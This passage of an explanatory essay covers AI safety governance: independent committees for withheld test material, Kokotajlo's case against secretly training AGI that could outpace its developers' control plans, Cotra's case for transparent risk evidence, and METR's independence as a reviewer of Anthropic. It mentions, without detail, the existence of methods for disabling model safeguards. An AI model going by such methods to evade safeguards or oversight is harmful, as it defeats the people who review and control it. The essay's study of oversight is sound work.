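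A public log would give the type of material withheld, the level, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could appeal on the grounds that the restriction was too broad, the committee wasn't independent, or the review was overdue. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the appeal.

Suppose the ten-person laboratory that was testing Osprey wants to withhold its biology questions. All ten researchers work on the project, so two of the three committee members must come from outside. If someone appeals, at least two of the three members who hear the appeal must be new. The laboratory would therefore need four outsiders if its lead researcher sat on both committees.

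This would take little time. If the laboratory made six such decisions and each took every member half a day, the total would be nine person-days. The laboratory's own researcher would supply three of them, out of the project's 910 person-days. Recruiting the outsiders would be harder. In a small field they are likely to be friends or competitors, and the laboratory would choose them. A foreign expert might also need an export licence to read some of the questions.

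The log could also reveal sensitive information. An entry such as "biology test questions" would not, but attackers who read "a method for disabling the safeguards on Osprey" would learn that such a method exists. The laboratory would therefore have to describe some material vaguely, which would leave critics little to challenge beyond the committee's membership and the date.

When a company uses a finding to justify releasing a model, the proposal also asks for a standing board that keeps minutes, like a university ethics board. A ten-person laboratory couldn't run one alone, but several small laboratories could share one. Even without a board, the proposal would improve on current practice because critics would know who made the decision and when it was due for review. However, the company with the most to hide could still decline to adopt it.

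### Training advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader case for openness in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He worried that a company might develop AI that outperforms its own researchers, use it internally to build even more capable AI, and tell almost nobody. The few people who knew would be busy, would share the company's incentives, and would have no outside experts to find flaws in their plan for controlling the AI. They could also gain enormous power by deciding what goals it served.

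The security argument against an announcement is that rivals would learn what was possible and spies would learn where to look. A public lead might also make everyone race harder. Kokotajlo used to find this persuasive, but came to think that rivals would race anyway and that foreign governments would find out before the public did. This happened with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies reported on while it was still secret from most Americans.

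Kokotajlo's argument requires a company to publish what its system can do, what goals the company is trying to give it, and why the company thinks it is safe, but not its weights or training methods. A company can often publish this information without revealing its commercial secrets. METR's November assessment is a hard case because evidence of how AI speeds up research also shows how to speed it up. The security argument for secrecy is strong for that kind of evidence, and private access for reviewers is the obvious compromise.

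Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much as they can. Cotra says companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Cotra adds that outside scientists have less to gain from going fast, and that if a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the reviewer was rigorous or just friendly. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't achievable, and METR itself didn't release the prompts or code for its report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

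### How independent the reviewers are

METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Reviewers can also be influenced by social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In the earlier model of reviewers, such ties would raise the chance of a shared blind spot.

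In September, Amodei promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, would fail the independence rules for accountants, and can have its access withdrawn by Anthropic at any time. The last point is the most serious, because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions.

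METR's record is better than this criticism implies. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to update the public version. The reviews in October and November were also critical. Social ties haven't stopped METR from publishing criticism, although it's impossible to know how much more a more distant reviewer would have criticized.

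The terms of each review also matter:

| Review | Evidence the reviewers had | Companies' power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's industry-wide pilot, early 2026 | Material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No right to approve the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | One internal report, written by Anthropic | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's research speed-up assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

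A veto is the most dangerous of these powers because a company can use it to hide the existence of a critical review. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft without being asked. METR expected different terms in future. In November it had the right to disclose redactions, which is an improvement because readers then know how much they are taking on trust.

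The companies couldn't block METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that alone didn't make it an audit. The report was a pilot, and METR cautioned that it hadn't designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

Reviewers have the least control over the choice of evidence. In October, Anthropic's staff had selected the evidence twice, first for the internal report and then for the public one, and METR could correct only for the second selection. A reviewer who drew transcripts at random from the company's records could start to correct for the first. It would also help if someone other than management could request a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, might do this. It can request an external review of the August report, but it hadn't done so when Mowshowitz (2026) examined the report in *Anthropic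 Risk Report*.
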